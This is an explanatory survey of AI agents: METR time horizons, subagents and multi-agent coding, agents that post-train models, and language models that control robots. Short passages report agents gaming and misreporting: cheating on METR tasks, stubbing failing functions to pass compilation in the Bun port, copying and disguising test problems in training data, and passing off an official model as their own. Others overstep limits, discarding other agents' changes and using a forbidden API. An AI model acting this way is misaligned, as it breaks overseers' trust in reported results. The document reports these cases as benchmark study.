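In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that agents' time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Progress then outpaced at least one careful forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a prediction that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks. But the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because estimating a horizon requires tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The very wide range for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from different ways of counting the attempts in which it cheated, and METR considers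 neither the lowest nor the highest estimate reliable.

Two reanalyses also found weaknesses lower on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise between GPT-4 and o1 fell within the easier range. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

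### From test tasks to real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are too artificial to be strong evidence about jobs. Software can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR accepts much of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when judged on overall quality instead of by an automatic score.

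In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam tried to measure the gap between estimates extrapolated from METR's scale and agents' performance on real tasks. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data, he calculated that agents reached 80 percent success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

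The choice of 80 percent makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50 percent horizon was probably around two or three hours. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models on METR's scale, which would make the gap at 50 percent roughly ten- to twentyfold. Part of that gap may come from the human times, because METR's testers were skilled programmers but often new to the problem, and a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Still, Naam's figures in minutes are more relevant than METR's in hours to a manager who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five.

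METR has begun to use other kinds of tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) chose five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a broader METR update published on 20 November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. An agent can't quickly test whether an evaluation is useful, so it has no dependable signal for when to revise its plan.

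## Language models that direct and train other models

An agent that has split a job into steps can give some of them to other models, which it runs through tool calls just as it runs a calculator. In 2023 developers used this mainly to give a text model abilities it lacked, such as seeing and drawing. By 2026 agents were mostly starting copies of general models to share long jobs, and some were also training new models.

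### HuggingGPT: one model in charge of many specialists

In early 2023, ChatGPT could read and write only text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download, offered many small models that could label photographs, recognise speech or draw pictures. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to direct these models in four stages: task planning, model selection, task execution and response generation.

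In one of their examples, a user asks for a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a person in a photograph, and for a spoken description. For the planning stage, ChatGPT's prompt contains a list of 24 permitted types of task and a few worked examples. ChatGPT replies with a structured list that gives each task a number, its inputs and the tasks it must wait for. The request became six tasks, along these lines:

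| Task | Input | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the pose | The photograph | Nothing |
| 2. Draw a picture in that pose | The pose and "a girl reading a book" | Task 1 |
| 3. Detect objects | The new picture | Task 2 |
| 4. Classify the picture | The new picture | Task 2 |
| 5. Write a caption | The new picture | Task 2 |
| 6. Turn text into speech | The caption | Task 5 |

Next, ChatGPT chooses a model for each task. The descriptions of all the models on Hugging Face would not fit in a prompt, so software picks out the models for the right type of task, ranks them by downloads and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. Downloads are a rough guide to quality, because a good new model may not have many.

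In the execution stage, software runs the pose detector and passes its output to the drawing model. Tasks 3, 4 and 5 don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. Finally, ChatGPT receives the plan, the names of the chosen models and all their results, and writes the reply.

Three experts judged the system on 130 requests, using different language models as the controller. Scores are in percent:

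| Controller | Plan could run | Plan made sense | Request satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.2 | 78.5 | 63.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.4 | 58.4 | 15.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 51.0 | 32.2 | 6.9 |

The same specialist models were available in each case, so the large differences come from the controller. Even with GPT-3.5, more than a third of requests failed, although nine in ten of its plans could run. To test planning on harder requests, Shen and colleagues had people write correct plans for 46 complex ones. GPT-4 got 41 percent of the simple sequences right and 58 percent of the plans with branches.

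The design also has drawbacks. It needs several calls to ChatGPT to answer each request, and a reply in the wrong format can halt the whole program. ChatGPT also receives only captions, labels and coordinates, so if the captioning model misses the book, ChatGPT can't check the picture for it.

General models can now process images directly, so many of these specialized models are no longer needed. Some remain useful, such as those that control a robot's movements. The model that directs the others doesn't have to be large. ToolOrchestra (2025), a project led by researchers at Nvidia, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters to call stronger models and other tools, rewarding low cost as well as correct answers.

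### Subagents for research

A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts and assigns part of a task. It may run on the same model as the agent that starts it, but it has its own context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that receives a question, writes a research plan and saves it outside its context window. The lead agent then starts several subagents, which search the web at the same time and report back. It can start more if the findings leave gaps, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end.

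The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The single agent ran its searches one after another and failed, while the lead agent divided the companies among subagents and succeeded.

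Anthropic measured the 90.2 percent gain on its own product with its own test, and the post doesn't give the underlying scores. The gain may also come as much from using more tokens as from dividing the work. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times, so the team of agents used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance. Subagents are a practical way to use more tokens because each has a fresh context window and they work in parallel, but a fair test of dividing the work would let the single agent use as many tokens as the team.

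Good instructions matter because a subagent has only the information the lead agent gives it. When an early lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Other early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic's engineers responded by having the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, suitable tools and the limits of each task. They also added rules about effort, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and using more than ten subagents only for complex research.

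A subagent can also leave out important information when it reports back. Suppose it reads the conditions of forty train tickets and reports that the cheapest fare from Vienna to Zurich is €74.90. If it doesn't mention that the ticket is non-refundable, the lead agent may buy the wrong ticket for a traveller whose plans could change. The lead agent could have requested the refund terms in its instructions, but only if it had predicted that they would matter.

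Splitting a task among subagents works best when the parts are independent and each result is short. For example, twelve subagents can look up fares on twelve unrelated routes. A single journey with four connections is harder to split, because a late arrival on one leg changes which trains are possible on the next. In 2025 Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for tasks where the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work, and noted that most coding tasks offered less parallel work than research. The lead agent in Anthropic's own system also had to wait for a whole group of subagents to finish and could not correct one that had gone wrong.

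Subagents usually work for the same developer, whereas the Agent2Agent protocol is meant for agents that belong to different companies. It connects agents to each other rather than to tools, as MCP does. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A travel company's agent could read a railway's card, ask the railway's agent to rebook a passenger and receive the result, without either company sharing its agent's internal data. Google announced the protocol in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 100 companies had announced support by then, though not all of them necessarily use it.

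### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

A large software project in May 2026 showed that some coding work can also be split many ways. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory manually, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run, but translating Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would have taken too long to be worthwhile. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate the code in 11 days.

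Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for all the agents. He tried the process on three files, then ran it on all 1,448. Over the project he used about 50 workflows, each a loop that took items from a list and assigned agents to them. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once.

In a typical loop, one Claude wrote the code, two more looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This separation was useful because a reviewer that had read the writer's justification might have accepted it too easily. One reviewer found a fault in code that had compiled without errors. The code gave a library some memory to close later but released it immediately, so the library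 would have used the memory after it was released.

About two minutes into the main run, several agents sharing one copy of the project began issuing commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including those of other agents. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when the goal was to make everything compile, some agents replaced the failing functions with empty ones. In both cases, he changed the instructions in the loop and let the agents redo the work instead of fixing the code himself.

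The compiler initially reported about 16,000 errors, which software sorted into groups for the agents. Bun's tests then provided more than a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and on 14 May every test passed on all six platforms.

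The tests still missed some mistakes, and the port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team later fixed. In one, Zig code checked a condition and changed some data in the same statement. The Rust statement looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from release builds. This removed the data change too, so the code worked in development but failed in the released version.

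Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, so these are an AI company's figures about its own model. Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun 1.4.0 inside it, when the latest numbered public release was 1.3.14. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code ships with the Rust version, but not his estimate of the labour saved.

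The port suited this method unusually well because the old program already defined the correct behaviour, the work divided naturally into files, and the compiler and tests could quickly reject bad code. A team designing a new program would have to work out much of this before it could divide the work among 64 agents.

### How an agent trains a model

An agent needs much the same tools to train a model as to port a program. It has to find and prepare data, write a training script, launch it on a suitable chip, read the results and decide what to change. MLE-bench, an early benchmark, consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The organisers of each contest had already chosen the measure of success. Later agents reached medal level in up to 47 percent of them.

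*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task closer to the work of AI companies, *post-training*. This is the stage that turns a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, into a useful assistant. The agent receives a small base model, a test on which to raise its score, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. It gets no training data or starter code. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests, for 28 tasks.

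In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the HumanEval score of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. HumanEval tests how well a model writes short Python functions. Claude first tried the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. Claude then searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that matched HumanEval, since training on the test questions would make the score meaningless.

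The agent's first training run used 203,178 examples. It hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38 percent complete. At that speed, the full run would have taken almost 15 hours, which the agent could have found out with a trial of a few minutes. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained successfully. The evaluation program then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file, and the model solved 28.7 percent of 150 problems. Another run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3 percent. The whole attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's own model usage cost $4.62.

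The expensive mistake here was starting the wrong training run. This fits OpenAI's estimate that its agents are much better at monitoring runs than at launching them.

The agents in Rank and colleagues' study all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, as a second stage on tasks whose answers software could check. The agents spent most of their effort selecting data and adjusting settings. They could launch the training from a command line with public libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL. Hugging Face has also published a skill that lets coding agents submit training jobs to rented chips.

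### Scores, and what lies behind them

PostTrainBench combines its seven tests into a weighted average. The weight of test i is

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ,official − sᵢ,base)

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Here s is the average score of either the base models or the official versions that their developers post-trained. On AIME, a mathematics competition, official models score 27.5 points above base models. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can write correct tool calls, the difference is 83.5 points. A point gained on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

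Rank and colleagues reported these averages in March 2026:

| Models tested | Weighted average, percent |
|---|---|
| Official post-trained models | 51.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Trained by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Base models | 7.5 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score, but this is less impressive given that a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the same models to 18.1 percent (fourth row). Many base models can already produce the right answer but write it in the wrong format, so much of the improvement came from the agents teaching them the format. Over a third of Opus 4.6's gain came from BFCL alone, where format matters most.

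The harness mattered too. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 percent with OpenAI's own Codex harness and 7.7 percent with OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

Agents sometimes train a model to beat its developer's official version on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on BFCL, compared with 67 percent for Google's version. But Google needed a model that could also hold a conversation and answer questions on many subjects, while the agent could sacrifice everything else for one score. This agent's BFCL results should also be treated with caution because in other runs it trained on the test's own questions, which Hugging Face hosts under the label "train".

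Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for such cheating and gave flagged runs the base model's score. In a later group of agents, it raised 23 flags. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted the official model as its own work.

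Another violation looks more like a memory failure. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's API. More than four hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so, probably because the restriction had dropped out of its context. The automated judge can miss violations, so some scores may still reflect cheating.

Scores rose considerably during 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, reports results for newer agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

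| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| BFCL, tool calls | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval, programming | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
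| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The base model's average was 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four fifths of the gap to the official model. In March, Opus 4.6 closed a little over a third. The comparison is rough because the March figure covers four base models and the November figure covers only one, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The remaining gap is widest in creative writing, where there is no simple way to check whether an answer is right.

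Other researchers are trying to raise the scores further. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improve the harness. DataMaster, for example, organises different data-preparation attempts in a tree and saves what it learns for later ones, while AutoTrainess gives the agent explicit workflows for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo instead produces large numbers of practice tasks that developers can use to train a model to be better at training models.

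### Research without a score to raise

Agents have also matched or beaten people at some other tasks where software can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples from earlier that year. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline for training a small GPT-2-like model quickly. Wen and colleagues reported that, in a limited comparison, a group of agents had done better than people at using a weaker model's supervision to train a stronger one. That problem interests safety researchers because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both reports come from the teams that built the agents.

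In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical account of the models, doesn't mention this contribution.

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research that has no score defined in advance. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors were the people best placed to judge the agents' work.

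The team gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, additional credit for computing chips, and free use of a computer and the web. The authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and completed all the technical work with only logistical help. Most of the colleagues the researchers had surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. The researchers also thought the agents' first ideas were similar to their own.

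The agents made mistakes when interpreting experimental results. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them after one poor result and settled for something weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

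The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't change the experiments. This suggests that models may be better at recognising weak research than at doing good research, in which case developers could use the reviews as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

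Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question after spending months on it. But the low scores don't seem to depend on one model or harness. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures.

These results are compatible with the rising scores on PostTrainBench, where an agent that abandons a good idea too soon still gets a score after every attempt and can see whether the replacement is better. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is answering open-ended questions and how much is raising known scores. A company that does mostly the second kind of work could automate much of it with agents that would fail both of these reviews.

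## Language models that control robots

An agent that trains a model can discard a bad attempt and start again from the same files, but a robot that knocks a cup off a table may break it and be unable to retry. A robot also needs very different commands from the ones a language model usually writes. To follow the instruction "Put the cup on the shelf", a robot arm needs angles for every joint many times a second, with corrections when the cup slips or the arm sags.

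Most developers therefore divide the work. A language model chooses the next *skill* (a short piece of behaviour, such as picking up a cup), and a separate controller moves the robot. There can be more than two layers. *CLIFT* (2026) describes an arrangement for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. One model uses images from the robot's head cameras to set targets for the next 1.6 seconds: joint angles for the arms and hands, and a speed and direction for the legs. A second controller turns these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

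### SayCan: useful times possible

A language model that gets a request for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has never had one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, avoided this with SayCan, a Google system that can choose only from skills the robot has already learned. Each skill has a short description, such as "find a sponge", and a score:

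score = p(ℓ | i) · p(c | s, ℓ)

Here i is the user's instruction, ℓ is the skill's description, s is the robot's current state, and c means the skill succeeds. The first factor is the probability that the language model gives the description as the next step of a plan. The second is a learned estimate of whether the robot can complete the skill from its current state. The researchers trained this estimate by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is roughly the chance of success. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

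Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge. These numbers are invented:

| Candidate skill | Useful | Possible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| "go to the table" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot used only the language model's probabilities, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Because it chooses the skill with the highest product of the two scores, it looks for a sponge first. Software then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every skill again. Once a sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The loop ends when "done" scores highest.

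Ahn and colleagues gave 101 instructions to a wheeled robot with one arm, using PaLM-540B as the language model. They tested it in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in the real office kitchen that the mock one copied. Human raters judged whether each plan was right and whether the robot carried it out. Results are in percent:

| Instructions | Mock kitchen, planned | Mock kitchen, carried out | Real kitchen, planned | Real kitchen, carried out |
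|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills (15) | 100 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Long tasks (15) | 73 | 47 | 73 | 47 |
| All 101 | 84 | 74 | 81 | 60 |

When the robot moved to the real kitchen, planning success fell by three percentage points and execution success by 14, so the new surroundings mainly disrupted the robot's movements. Without the estimates of what was possible, the system planned 67 percent of the instructions correctly in the mock kitchen instead of 84 percent. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that tested whether the plan fitted the current state of the robot and the room, where the system planned 18 percent correctly without the estimates and 64 percent with them.

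About two thirds of SayCan's errors came from the language model, which often stopped too early on long tasks, for example after bringing one of two objects. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing a drawer, however, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33 percent of them.

### Programs, images and action tokens

A list of fixed skills is a clumsy way to express "move every cup that is close to the edge". Code as Policies (2022), also from Google, had a language model write a program that called the robot's functions. For an invented set of functions, such a program might read:

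```python
for cup in find_objects("cup"):
    if distance_to_edge(cup) < 0.05:
        pick_up(cup)
        place(cup, on="tray")
```

The model writes the loop and the five-centimetre test, but an engineer still has to provide a working `pick_up` function. Microsoft's ChatGPT for Robotics (2023) applied the same idea to ChatGPT. An engineer described the available functions in the prompt, ChatGPT wrote a program, and a person inspected it or tried it in a simulator before a real robot ran it. The method is still in use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics-ER, a robotics reasoning model that can write its own control code, succeeded two to three times as often as the ordinary Gemini 2.0.

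In early versions of this approach, the language model received only text, so other software had to find and name the objects around the robot. PaLM-E (2023) converted camera images and sensor readings into the same kind of internal numbers that represent words. This let the model base its plan on the scene itself, though separate controllers still carried out the plan. RT-2 (2023) trained the model to choose the movements too. It divided an arm's possible motions into numbered steps and trained the model to produce those numbers as tokens, which software converted back into motion. Such a system is called a *vision-language-action model*, or action model for short.

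### Gemini Robotics

By September 2025, Google's robot system, Gemini Robotics 1.5, paired a reasoning model with an action model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), both were Gemini models given further training on different data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the newest version, released on 30 July 2026. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, plans tasks that take several minutes and tracks their progress. Its main action model can control a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand. A smaller action model runs on the robot without an internet connection and typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

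The reasoning model ER 2 controls robots through tool calls. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a developer declares an action model or a navigation program as a tool, alongside others such as Google Search, and streams live video to ER 2. In one demonstration, ER 2 used the navigation and arm controls of Spot, a four-legged robot, to fetch popcorn. It can work out the next step while the robot is still moving, which shortens the pauses between steps.

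A calculator returns an answer when it finishes, but a physical task may give no such signal. A half-tightened light bulb can look much like a tight one, so ER 2 has to judge progress from video. In Google's tests, it placed frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for random guessing. It did better at finding when a particular event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, which could be long enough to overfill a small cup.

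The reasoning model also depends on what the action model can do. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates from Google's own charts. The humanoid Apollo unscrewed a bulb in 92 percent of attempts but screwed one in in 36 percent. It succeeded in 44 percent of attempts at tying a rubbish bag, 40 percent with a ziplock bag and 32 percent with a dustpan. It picked an object up from a table in 68.4 percent of attempts. At that rate and without retries, it would clear three objects from a table about 32 percent of the time. Good planning can include retries, but it can't provide a skill that the action model lacks.

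### Tests against people

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, tested the planning model by itself. The researchers, at the company Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with cameras and a tray but no arms, so dexterity played no part. The model worked in a ReAct-style loop with tools for driving, taking photographs, reading a map and sending messages. The overall job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Three people who didn't know the building or the tasks operated the robot with the same tools. Success rates are in percent:

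| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Identify the one with butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user takes the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
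| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, so the differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be chance. Even Opus 4.1's 60 percent on route planning overstates its ability. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, regardless of walls, and Sharrock and colleagues think repeated failures let the robot drift round a corner by luck. They also found that the models did not wait long before moving on. Grok 4, for example, sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after giving notice that the butter had arrived.

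Gemini ER 1.5, the version with extra training for robots, averaged only 27 percent. Sharrock and colleagues concluded that such training doesn't improve practical judgement. That conclusion may be too strong, because Google hadn't disclosed which Gemini 2.5 model ER 1.5 came from, and it ran at a speed similar to the smaller model, Flash.

Language models can also help people program robots. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two teams of four employees a robot dog each and asked each team to program its dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, and nobody on either team had much experience with robots. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the dog's sensors, where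 the other team followed a false claim online and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball on its own. The experiment compared only two teams on one day, and employees who use Claude every day may work unusually badly without it.

Before that experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 had got stuck on connecting to the dog when it tried alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, a follow-up with the same title, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

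| Who wrote the software | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still could not get the ball back. Its program moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with poor control. People using a hand controller had learned to bring the ball back by seeing how far each nudge went wrong and adjusting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience later programmed the dog to fetch successfully, which showed that the dog was capable of the task.

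Spatial judgement was also the weak point when models controlled a drone. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested 15 models on the parts of a task in which a drone had to find and follow a particular person in an office. It split the task into five parts and compared the models with algorithms that Andon Labs staff had written with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the algorithms on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on only three parts on average. It did worst at turning video of the office into a 3D model. When it flew a real drone, errors in the 3D model carried over into navigation, and it steered the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

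### General models that move the arm themselves

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, has cast doubt on whether a robot needs a separate action model. Astra can output the exact position a gripper should move to, based on camera images. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compared it with 40 specialised systems on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. Astra came first with a 22.5 percent success rate, against 19.3 percent for the best specialised system, DM0.5. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.9 percent.

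Astra's lead comes from one of the five categories, tasks labelled "Open", where it succeeded 31 percent of the time and DM0.5 succeeded 2.1 percent of the time. Averaged over the other four categories, DM0.5 was ahead, 23.7 percent to 20.4 percent. DM0.5 was also four times as successful as Astra on tasks that needed precision. Astra held first place only briefly, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

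Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine general models on a pair of real arms. For each arm, the model's tool call contains seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. Ordinary software works out the joint angles. The model then receives new camera images and makes its next call, up to 40 calls in all. The six tasks included stacking bowls and putting three objects in a safe, and incomplete work earned partial credit.

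Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4 percent, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Most of these points came from partial progress, since complete successes were fairly rare. In the bowl-stacking task, the bowls' sides were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held one or not, so the only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. The five stronger models usually did this and completed the task in at least 70 percent of attempts. The four weaker ones often let go of bowls they already held, and none succeeded in more than 25 percent of attempts. No model managed to stand two bottles upright, partly because the bottles were almost out of the arms' reach.

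The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. But four months is a short period for a trend, and a score of 48 percent can double only once more. GPT-6 Astra graded the attempts from video and was also one of the models tested, so small differences in the ranking are not very reliable.

Other results depend heavily on the set-up. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small test by Toloka, a company that sells training data. Astra succeeded 25 percent of the time when it chose ready-made movements from text descriptions, as in SayCan. With camera images and direct control, it succeeded 90 percent of the time on a harder test, at about $5 an attempt. But Leet and colleagues cite an Anthropic simulation study in which models that moved robots directly were less reliable than models that wrote code to control them or directed other controllers.

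### Delay and errors that cannot be undone

Language models are slow at controlling robots directly. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds. A robot arm on a table can pause between commands, but not always safely. In Leet and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon took so long between actions that an arm sometimes overheated from holding itself up in a strained position.

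Speed also costs money. Astra on OpenAI's fastest service completed a part of a task every 1.1 minutes for $4.51, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.2 minutes and cost $0.38. This is one reason to keep the planning model small. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) says that ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the company's faster models. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher quoted by Understanding Robots, doubts that Astra will replace specialised models, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, which would probably still need a small onboard model in case the connection failed.

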